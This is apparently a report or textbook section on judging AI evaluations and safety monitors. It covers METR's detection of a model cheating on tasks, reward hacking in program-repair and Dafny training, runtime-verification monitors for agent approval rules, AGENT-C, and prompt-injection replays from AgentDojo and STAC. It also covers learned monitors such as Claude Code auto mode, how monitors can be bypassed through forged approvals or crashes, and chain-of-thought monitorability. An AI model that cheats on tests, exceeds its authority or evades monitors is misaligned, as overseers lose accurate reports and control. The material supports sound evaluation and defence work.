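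METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

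The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated:

| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given; far beyond the tasks' reliable range |

None of these rules recovers the missing information. A model that stole an answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three results also count undetected cheating as success. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores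 supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

Suppose a customer will buy only a model with a time horizon of at least 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol fails this requirement if cheating counts as failure and meets it under the other two rules. Now suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for every model above 50 hours. The developer avoids the safeguards only if cheating counts as failure. Counting cheating as failure therefore makes a rule stricter for a customer checking ability but more lenient for a regulator checking for danger.

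A claim that a model "passed the evaluation" therefore means little unless the developer says how it searched for cheating, how much it found and how it scored those cases. The developer should also say if another reasonable scoring rule would reverse the result. It should report the exact instructions too, because METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Finding out which failure it is

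The quickest way to begin is to take one bad output and look for the line of the specification that it breaks. If there is no such line, a requirement is missing. Otherwise, new test cases can usually show why the existing tests didn't reveal the problem.

| Failure | Symptom | Test that separates it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The output is unwanted, but the written specification permits it | Break the program on purpose and see whether it still satisfies the specification | Write the missing requirement, then try new deliberate faults |
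| Underspecified model | The system does well on new cases of the usual kind and badly on a different kind | Retrain with several seeds; usual scores stay level while scores on the different kind spread out | Add data or constraints that separate the models, and choose between them by stress test |
| Gamed objective | The system does well on the known test and badly on new cases of the same kind | Change the test inputs slightly and look for stored answers or interference with the scoring | Replace the exposed tests, protect the scoring and rescore earlier results |

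If every retrained model fails on the different kind of case to about the same degree, the likelier cause is what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. The training data then favours the wrong solution, so choosing another seed won't help. This can happen when skin-cancer images include ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious spots.

In the sorting example, each remedy fixes one fault. Adding the permutation requirement rules out the empty-list program. It doesn't improve the weaker of the two learned sorters, whose training answers were already correct permutations. The lookup program still passes, because its stored answers meet the full requirement on every published test. Requiring a proof that covers all inputs would expose both the weaker sorter and the lookup program, but such proofs are rarely available for large neural networks.

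Training and testing on long lists would fix the problem with the learned sorters. The empty-list program would still pass, because an empty list is in order however long the input was, and if the company publishes the long lists, someone can add them to the lookup table. Secret tests would stop the lookup table from passing, but the empty-list program will still pass if they check only ordering, and the two learned sorters will tie again if they contain only short lists.

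D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that also suit the incident-response agent. Engineers can score the agent separately for each type of server, or test it on incidents from a data centre it has never seen. They can also present the same incident twice, once with a valid approval and once without, and check that the agent makes the repair only when it has approval. Testing a single trained agent shows whether that agent fails, but engineers have to train and test several to find out whether the training process is underspecified.

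### Two failures at once

GenProg's empty list involved both a missing requirement and a gamed objective. The tests already lacked the requirement before GenProg ran, and GenProg exploited the omission in its search for a higher score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the same combination in a language model trained to write verified Dafny programs. One task required only that the answer be zero or more, so the model could earn the full reward by returning a constant. The verifier was right each time, so a better verifier would not have helped.

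Either failure can also occur alone. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. The original program did so anyway, and nobody had exploited the omission. Researchers discovered the omission when they disabled the code that removes duplicate requests and the program still passed verification. In other tasks in the Dafny training study, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The outputs were correct, but the model had avoided the exercise, which was to write the algorithm.

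METR's tasks are harder to classify because they had two specifications, the written instructions and the automatic scoring code. The instructions disallowed some of the strategies that the model used, but the scoring code gave credit for the result anyway. Whether the failure looks like a broken rule or a missing requirement therefore depends on which specification someone reads.

For such cases, it helps to know whether the system interfered with the scoring or exploited what the scoring accepts, a distinction that *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) makes. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program that deleted the files containing the target answers, after which the scoring function gave every candidate full marks. Write-protecting the files would have stopped that program, but it would not have prevented GenProg's empty-list solution.

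A missing requirement can also make it harder to notice that a model is underspecified. Suppose the company trains two sorters to rank incidents by severity, and nobody says how to order equally severe incidents. One sorter keeps them in order of arrival and the other doesn't. If the incident team relies on arrival order, the company needs to add that requirement. It also needs training examples with ties, or the next sorter may not follow the new rule.

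An underspecified training process can also produce gaming in some runs and not in others. Two versions of the incident-response agent might score equally well in simulation, where every server name begins with "test". One version always waits for approval, while the other has learned to wait only when it sees that prefix. Renaming the simulated servers would expose the second version. The next training run might produce a version that relies on a different clue, such as the time of day when simulated incidents begin, so the company has to check every version it deploys.

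## Judging a monitor built from a written rule

The company has to test every new version of the incident-response agent, but it can keep the same rule-derived monitor. Such a monitor is a program built from a written rule, and its output depends only on the events in a trace, not on how the model produced them.

### Building the approval monitor

The earlier formula for the approval rule mentioned explicit times. Engineers who build monitors usually replace the times with temporal operators:

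always ∀i ( Repair(i) → once Approve(i) )

"Once" looks back along the trace, so `once Approve(i)` is true if an approval for incident i has already occurred. To turn the formula into a program, it helps to start with a single incident, A, and ask what the program has to remember. It needs to know whether an approval for A has occurred and, if not, whether the agent has already made a repair. Three states are enough:

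| State | On "approve A" | On "repair A" | On any other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (the start) | go to Approved | go to Broken | stay | undecided |
| Approved | stay | stay | stay | satisfied |
| Broken | stay | stay | stay | violated |

The verdicts follow from a general definition. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, define what a monitor returns after a finite trace σ by considering every way in which the run could continue:

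- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of σ meets the rule
- violated, if no infinite continuation of σ meets the rule
- undecided, otherwise

In the Waiting state, the verdict is undecided because the next event could be an approval, after which nothing can break the rule for A, or a repair, which breaks it permanently.

Engineers usually work out the states with an algorithm rather than by hand. The standard algorithm, which Ferrando and Cardoso summarise, builds one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. After any finite trace, each automaton shows whether some continuation could still make its formula true. The algorithm then combines the two automata into one machine, which returns "satisfied" if only the original formula can still come true and "violated" if only the negation can.

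The monitor keeps a separate copy of the three-state automaton for each incident. On the trace "diagnose A, approve A, repair A, report A", the copy for A returns undecided, satisfied, satisfied, satisfied. On "diagnose B, approve A, repair B", the copy for B returns undecided, undecided, violated. The approval moves only A's copy to Approved, so B's copy is still in Waiting when B is repaired, which breaks the rule.

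The full rule also covers incidents that haven't happened yet. The monitor can report a violation as soon as one copy reaches Broken, but it can never report that the agent has satisfied the whole rule, because the agent might repair incident C tomorrow without approval. Even after the first trace, the overall verdict is undecided, and a dashboard that shows it as a green tick misreports it as satisfied.

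Like the earlier formula, this monitor ignores withdrawn approvals, because A's copy never leaves Approved. Engineers who want withdrawals to count need a different formula:

always ∀i ( Repair(i) → ( ¬Withdraw(i) since Approve(i) ) )

The revised rule requires each repair to follow an approval that has not been withdrawn. The new automaton returns from Approved to Waiting when a manager withdraws the approval. Its Approved state now gives the verdict "undecided", since a withdrawal followed by a repair could still break the rule. Each monitor correctly checks its own version of the rule, so on the trace "approve A, withdraw A, repair A", the old monitor ends with "satisfied" for incident A and the new one with "violated".

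### What a finite trace can settle

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that once a monitor of this kind returns "satisfied" or "violated", it returns the same verdict after every later event. The monitor must therefore wait until the evidence is conclusive, which never happens for some rules.

A single deletion refutes the rule "the agent never deletes a database", but no finite trace can confirm it, because the agent could still delete one later. A single report confirms "the agent eventually files a report", but no finite trace can refute it, because the agent could still file one later. No finite trace can confirm or refute "every request is eventually answered". Whatever has happened so far, the agent could answer all outstanding requests and receive no more, or it could receive a request and never answer it.

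A rule is worth monitoring if it is monitorable. Under a common definition from Pnueli and Zaks, this means that every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to a final verdict. A final verdict must always remain possible, even if it never arrives. The first two rules meet this condition, but "every request is eventually answered" does not.

A weaker definition requires only that some trace lead to a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso give an abstract example that fits this rule: either the run starts with an alert and the agent eventually files a report, or it starts with a scheduled check and the agent keeps sending status messages forever. A report settles the verdict if the run starts with an alert, but no finite trace can settle it if the run starts with a scheduled check. Ferrando and Cardoso still recommend monitoring such rules, provided that the monitor detects when it can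 no longer reach a verdict and shuts down to free memory.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, arrange the definitions by what the monitor promises:

| Promise | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Sound | Never returns a wrong final verdict |
| Informative | Is sound and reaches a final verdict on at least one run |
| Persistently informative | Is sound and can still reach a final verdict after any finite trace |
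| Violation-complete | Is sound and catches every run that breaks the rule |

Soundness alone tells you little about a monitor, since one that always returns "undecided" is sound for every rule. Persistently informative monitors correspond to the common definition of monitorability, and informative monitors correspond to the weaker definition. The approval monitor is violation-complete because every unapproved repair sends one of the monitor's copies to Broken.

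The difference between the last two rows matters to a buyer because a vendor can truthfully call a rule monitorable even if its monitor misses every violation of one part. Aceto and colleagues consider a rule that failure never occurs and success eventually does. For the incident-response agent, this might be "no unapproved repairs, and the agent eventually resolves the incident". The rule is monitorable under the common definition because an unapproved repair could produce a verdict at any point. But an agent that never repairs anything breaks the second half of the rule, and the monitor will never report it.

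Engineers can get around some of these limits because an agent's run normally ends. If the trace includes an explicit end marker, a monitor can check at that point whether any request is still unanswered. This changes the rule slightly, from requiring an answer "eventually" to requiring one "before the run ends", and the verdict may come too late to help.

Researchers who study reasoning models also use "monitorability" in an unrelated sense, to mean how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning.

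### Watching and refusing

The definition of a runtime-verification monitor does not require it to act on its verdict. It may read a log the next morning and report that the agent repaired a server without approval. Many monitors only detect violations, though *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes runtime verification as a way to "detect or even enforce safety".

A reference monitor checks each request that a program on a shared computer makes for files or devices against a list of permissions, and it must be able to refuse the request. James Anderson set out the idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. He required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyse, which are the same three requirements as in NIST's catalogue.

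Engineers could turn the approval monitor into a reference monitor by placing it between the model and the software that runs tool calls. When the agent proposes an unapproved repair, the monitor refuses the call and stays in Waiting. The Broken state remains in the design, but no completed repair should ever reach it. (Whether the trace should record a refused repair as a repair is a question for the section on connecting monitors.)

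Anderson's requirements now apply to more than the automaton. If the agent can edit the approval register, it can grant itself permission without touching the monitor. If it has a general command-line tool, it may be able to restart a server without calling `restart`. The three-state table is small enough to check on paper, but the analysis also has to cover the code that recognises repairs and approvals. A mistake in that code has the same effect as a mistake in the table.

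Refusing also has limits. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) proved that mechanisms that watch a single run and stop it when the next step would break a policy can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism decides from the events so far, so it can't enforce a condition that depends on comparing different runs. It also must not stop a run that would have ended up complying, so the violation must be one that no later event could undo.

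The approval rule passes this test. "The agent eventually resolves every incident" fails, since stopping the agent doesn't resolve incidents. "No report reveals anything about a stored key" also fails, since it is a hyperproperty. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as "send no report after reading a key", but that also blocks harmless reports.

Schneider's result identifies policies that such a mechanism cannot enforce, but it doesn't show that every safety property can be enforced in practice. For example, a thirty-minute deadline for resolving incidents is a safety property, but a monitor that stops the agent in the twenty-ninth minute can't prevent the deadline from passing.

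### AGENT-C and conformance to encoded rules

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor that can refuse an agent's tool calls. Their system, AGENT-C, has its own language for rules about the order of calls. In that language, the approval rule for restarts might read:

`Before(restart(incident=i), True, approve(incident=j), i == j)`

This requires an earlier `approve` call with the same incident number, and `True` means that the rule applies to every restart. When the model proposes a call, AGENT-C goes through four steps:

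1. It looks up any facts about the tools that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic and asks Z3, an automatic solver, whether some continuation could still satisfy the rules.
4. If the solver finds that one could, AGENT-C runs the call. Otherwise it discards the call and makes the model try again.

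AGENT-C therefore allows a call when the verdict is "satisfied" or "undecided" and refuses it when the verdict is "violated". The published algorithm also refuses the call if the solver fails to answer. After a set number of failed attempts, the model receives an error message.

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a policy document for each group. One retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks in which the agent conformed to the policies, and the percentage it completed while conforming.

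| Model and tasks | Conformed, no monitor | Conformed, AGENT-C | Completed, no monitor | Completed, AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

The gain is large and didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, but tasks took longer. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per task rose from 333 seconds to 480.

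The 100 per cent figure measures conformance to the τ-bench policies as Kamath and colleagues encoded them in AGENT-C's language. They also prove that a trace that complies with the encoded rules still complies after AGENT-C adds a call. If the scoring used the same rules, a correct implementation had to reach 100 per cent. In that case, the result is good evidence that the software works, but no evidence that the encoding captures the policy documents.

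Kamath and colleagues also report zero harm on 17 adversarial tasks in each setting. Without AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29.4 per cent of the adversarial retail runs. But they count a run as harmful only if the agent both breaks the policy and reaches the harmful goal. By this definition, full conformance implies zero harm, and a harmful action that the policy permits would not count.

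The company would need to check where AGENT-C gets its information about approvals. Some τ-bench policies require the customer to confirm an action, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which records the confirmation in the trace. If the model calls this tool without asking the customer, the trace will still show the confirmation that the rule requires. In Ferrando's incident-response design, by contrast, the model's own statement doesn't count as approval.

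AGENT-C can also query the current state of a tool, so a rule could check the approval register directly instead of relying on the model. However, the design assumes that no other process changes that state, and a manager withdrawing an approval would break this assumption. If the withdrawal arrives just after AGENT-C reads the register, the restart can still go ahead.

AGENT-C's language also has an `After` rule, which can require the agent to close every file it opens, but AGENT-C can't force the model to make the required call. If the model ends the session without making it, the system marks the ending as an error. The proof that whole runs comply covers only runs that end without that mark. Schneider's result would lead us to expect this limit.

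### Replaying recorded attacks from AgentDojo and STAC

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked whether temporal rules would detect attacks in the published logs of two benchmarks. They converted the recorded tool calls into events and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules that refer to data and time limits. No agent ran during the study, so the monitor had no live tool calls to block. One benchmark, AgentDojo, tests agents against instructions that attackers hide in emails and other text. The other, STAC, contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

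They wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- disabling a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or its settings

A rule fired in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent) in AgentDojo's recorded runs of GPT-4o. The monitor flagged the harmful final step in 347 of 483 STAC chains (71.8 per cent).

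The rules also fired in 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs, or 29.3 per cent (95 per cent interval 22.0 to 37.8). If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about 7 of every 297 flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help people choose runs to review but are too imprecise to block actions automatically.

This imprecision came largely from the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains did. Without approvals, the rule "a transfer needs an earlier approval" fires on every transfer, so a simple list of risky words would have given the same verdicts. The 70.1 per cent therefore measures the share of successful attacks that involved one of the listed kinds of action, and shows little about how well temporal rules would work on complete logs.

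Each AgentDojo run has one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything the agent proposes. Better parsing couldn't have recovered approvals that were never given. In τ-bench, the user keeps talking to the agent, and in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded conversations the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a rule would catch.

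None of the attack logs had real timestamps either, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test time limits. In one of them, MonPoly accepted a data export made 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. A similar rule could catch the incident-response agent using a three-week-old approval, but only if the company records when each approval and repair took place.

Rules worked better where the logs contained useful history. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "every transfer needs an approval" with a rule that fires only if the recipient is missing from earlier account data. On GPT-4o's runs, the share of ordinary runs that set off an alarm fell from 44.0 to 24.0 per cent (only 5 fewer runs out of 25), while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. Across all the models in the benchmark, the new rule removed 75 alarms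 in 700 ordinary banking runs and added none.

An attacker can corrupt that history. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in each flagged banking run that made the attacker's account look like a known recipient. The rule stopped firing in 94.0 per cent of 403 runs. They then changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any run, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

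The two versions of the rule gave identical results on logs without the planted line, so an evaluation without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness. The stronger version can still fail, because an attacker who controls the lookup tool could supply a false answer.

A rule about the order of actions can't check what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues ran the same five rules on R-Judge, a benchmark whose unsafe records often involve bad advice or a breach of privacy. The rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. A rule-derived monitor for the incident-response agent can search each report for the exact text of a stored key, but it will miss a sentence that describes the key in other words.

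### What the guarantee depends on

A correct monitor for the approval rule catches every violation in the events it receives. If every repair must also pass through the monitor, and the monitor can block it, no unapproved repair takes effect. Anyone judging such a claim should check the rule, the events and the monitor's place in the system separately, because success in one is not evidence of success in the others.

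A useful way to test the rule is to write a few short traces and ask the people who run the servers which ones they would accept. The traces should include a withdrawn approval, an old approval and an approval for a different incident. Comparing several monitoring programs doesn't test the rule. Kekatos and colleagues gave the STAC rules to MonPoly, to a version of it with a machine-checked proof, and to an independent tool called DejaVu, and all three flagged 347 chains. This agreement shows that the programs computed the formula correctly, but they would also agree if the formula were wrong.

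The events depend on the code that interprets each tool call. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by fragments of their names, and the classifications exactly matched a person's labels for 47 of 54 tools. At first, they treated the fragment "ack" as a sign of approval, but it also matched unrelated tools in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Fixing this and a related error raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent with no change to the rules.

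A more serious case remains in STAC, where one chain searches a database, reads from it, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The monitor treated the third call as an approval and raised no alert, although every chain in STAC is an attack. A company should ask who can produce an event that counts as approval, and whether the agent itself can.

The channel that carries events to the monitor can also lose, reorder, corrupt or repeat them. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study which rules still give trustworthy verdicts when this happens. Under the approval rule, a lost approval causes a false alarm, and a lost repair hides a violation. If the agent repairs a server and a manager approves the repair afterwards, swapping the two events makes the run look compliant. Repeated events do no harm under the basic rule,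 but they could make an approval expire early under Ferrando's rule, which counts steps.

To check whether the agent can get around the monitor, engineers can list every tool, account and password through which the agent could change a server, then try an unapproved change through each one. They should repeat the test with the monitor switched off. If the repair still goes through, an attacker can get around the monitor just by crashing it. Engineers can also measure the delay between the monitor's decision and the repair, because a manager who withdraws approval in between may be too late to stop it.

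## Judging a monitor that is a trained model

A monitor that searches reports for the exact text of a stored key won't catch a report that says "the password is the name of our first office plus the year it opened". Catching that requires a monitor that can interpret language, which in practice means a trained model. A trained model has error rates instead of a guarantee, so a buyer has to examine those rates and the cases used to measure them.

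### From input to alarm

A learned monitor scores a record of the agent's work and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The record can be a single message, a history of actions, or the agent's written reasoning (the text a reasoning model produces before it answers or acts, also called its chain of thought). Depending on how the company set up the monitor, the alarm might block the action, alert a person, or add an entry to a log that someone reads days later.

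When the monitor is a language model that answers yes or no, there may be no visible score to compare with a threshold, and the wording of its instructions determines how readily it flags an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first let through routine operations such as reading files. A language model then judges each remaining action in two stages before the action runs. It first gives a one-word answer under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

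A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue for its actions, and removes tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. Restoring both made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed the fewest of these actions when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

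This design would need changes for the incident-response agent. Approvals reach that agent as tool outputs, so a monitor with the same inputs as Claude Code's would never receive them. The company would have to send the approvals to the monitor separately, from a source the agent can't edit.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Over a million actions, it produces these results:

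| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are right. In general, if π is the share of actions that are harmful, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

πt / ( πt + (1 − π)f )

Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly help here, since even a monitor that caught all of them would raise only five more correct alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent for half the alarms to be correct.

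Overall accuracy doesn't show how good a monitor is, either. This monitor classifies about 99 per cent of actions correctly, but one that never raises an alarm would classify about 99.99 per cent correctly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the wrong outputs that the agent actually produces.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. If a person spends two minutes on every alarm, true or false, reviewing the alarms from the million actions takes about 336 hours. If a false alarm only makes the agent try another route, the company may hardly notice, although a blocked repair during an outage could be expensive.

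Companies rarely know how common harmful actions are. The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. This suggests that one in 10,000 is a reasonable figure for the example, although the alert rate can differ from the rate of harmful actions because it includes false alarms and leaves out anything the monitor missed.

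### Error rates that developers report

Anthropic tested the Claude Code monitor on its employees' real tool calls, on real "overeager" actions (where the agent was trying to help but exceeded its authority), and on synthetic attempts to send data out. The table gives the results as percentages.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
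|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The second stage reduces false alarms but misses more overeager actions. If one action in 10,000 were overeager, a million actions would include 100 of them. The first stage alone would catch 93 of those and raise about 85,000 false alarms. Both stages together would catch 83 and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so about 2 per cent of all alarms would be correct.

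The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the test.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but was wrong about whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. This kind of error is worrying for the incident-response agent because its main rule is about whether an approval covers a particular repair.

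Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares a later version of the monitor with human reviewers. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89 per cent. The testers also became less careful during a session: they refused about 17 per cent early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer guarding a production database would probably do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and the incident-response agent makes such changes.

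The same report gives a miss rate of 7 per cent, down from 12, on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic had already used some of those attacks to improve the monitor, and it warns against reading 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic. The 17, 11 and 7 per cent miss rates come from three different sets of cases, so they don't show steady improvement.

In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions succeeded with the monitor on, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with it off. This is not strong evidence for the monitor, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

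BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an outside stress test, reports a much worse result. The monitored agent completed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded its authority, a miss rate of 81 per cent. Among the kinds of action that the fixed rules pass to the classifier, the rate was 70.3 per cent. The test deliberately varied the reach and risk of each task, so it doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. But if the account is accurate, a buyer whose instructions are often vague should expect more misses than Anthropic's figures suggest.

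OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a second model reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had approved. The second figure implies few false alarms only if the users were right to approve those requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the requests they see, and many probably do so by reflex.

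Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security. Their own testers misled it into approving commands. The reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so its error rates don't cover anything Codex does inside it.

### Monitorability of written reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch a bad plan behind a harmless-looking action, but only if the reasoning reveals what drove the agent. Researchers call the degree to which it does so monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measure it with a score that they summarise as:

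monitorability = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag. The monitor in the base-rate example would score 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The formula doesn't include how common harmful actions are, so a monitor can score 0.94 even when more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false.

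In practice the score is harder to calculate, because nobody can see what caused a single answer. Xiong and colleagues gave models the same question with and without a misleading hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option B. A second language model then read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. But a model that chose B after seeing the hint might have chosen it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that there are therefore no correct labels for individual answers, so researchers have to estimate the true-positive rate from the averages.

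Suppose the model chooses B 10 per cent of the time without the hint and 50 per cent with it. The hint accounts for (50 − 10) / 50 = 80 per cent of the B answers given after a hint, and a good monitor should flag at least that share. If it flags 60 per cent of those answers, its adjusted true-positive rate is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The adjusted rate is capped at 1.

The score also uses two true-negative rates, one for answers given without the hint and one for answers where the model saw the hint but didn't follow it. The full score is the adjusted true-positive rate multiplied by the geometric mean of these two rates. With an adjusted true-positive rate of 0.75 and true-negative rates of 0.99 and 0.90, the score is 0.75 × √(0.99 × 0.90), or about 0.71.

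A monitor's overall score can stay the same even when its detection and false-alarm rates both rise. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports one setting where making the influence on the model explicit raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points, but the score stayed at about 0.49 because false alarms increased too. A buyer should therefore ask for both rates as well as the score.

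The name doesn't always refer to the same formula either. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a "monitorability score" that includes only the adjusted true-positive rate. A monitor that flags every case gets the maximum on that score and 0 on the one Xiong and colleagues use. The result also depends on what the monitor reads. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found much lower scores when the monitor saw only the final response instead of the reasoning.

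### How training changes monitorability

Earlier research had found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, even though the training rewards only correct answers and proper formatting. To find out when this "free gift" appears, Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, with about 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and mixtures of these. They measured monitorability throughout training.

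The gain depended heavily on the training data. Over the first 300 steps, the gain averaged 0.17 for instruction following and 0.06 for science. Most of the improvement came early, and the models trained on mathematics later lost some of it. When Xiong and colleagues added a stage of instruction-following training to models trained on the other subjects, the peak score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one.

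Better task performance didn't reliably make reasoning more monitorable, and in some subjects one rose as the other fell. The smaller model's average score was 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. A company that retrains its incident-response agent to resolve more incidents could therefore make the agent's reasoning less informative without noticing.

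Xiong and colleagues also found that higher scores went with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. This is a reason to be careful with the score, because a model might mention the hint because it attends closely to the prompt, while its reasoning is just a plausible account of an answer it reached another way. To test this, they changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the score for the larger model but were less consistent for the smaller one.

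They regard monitorability as a property of the model being watched, regardless of which monitor reads its reasoning. Their evidence only partly supports this. When they repeated the scoring with a different monitor, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98 on medical questions but 0.62 on code. Even when the correlation is high, one monitor could still give consistently lower scores than the other. The models were also small and the influences were planted hints, so the study provides little evidence of how today's large agents would score on real work.

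In runtime verification, by contrast, monitorability is a property of a rule and depends on whether finite observation can show that the rule has been followed or broken. The approval rule is monitorable whichever model runs the agent, and engineers can prove this before the agent exists. Monitorability in the other sense is a matter of degree, and engineers need to measure it again after each round of training. A vendor could truthfully say that its agent's rules are monitorable even if nobody can tell from the agent's reasoning why it acts.

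### Two meanings of "trusted"

The field of AI control studies how to use AI models safely even if they might work against their developers. In this field, a trusted monitor is a weaker model that is judged unlikely to work against its overseers and is used to score the behaviour of a stronger model.

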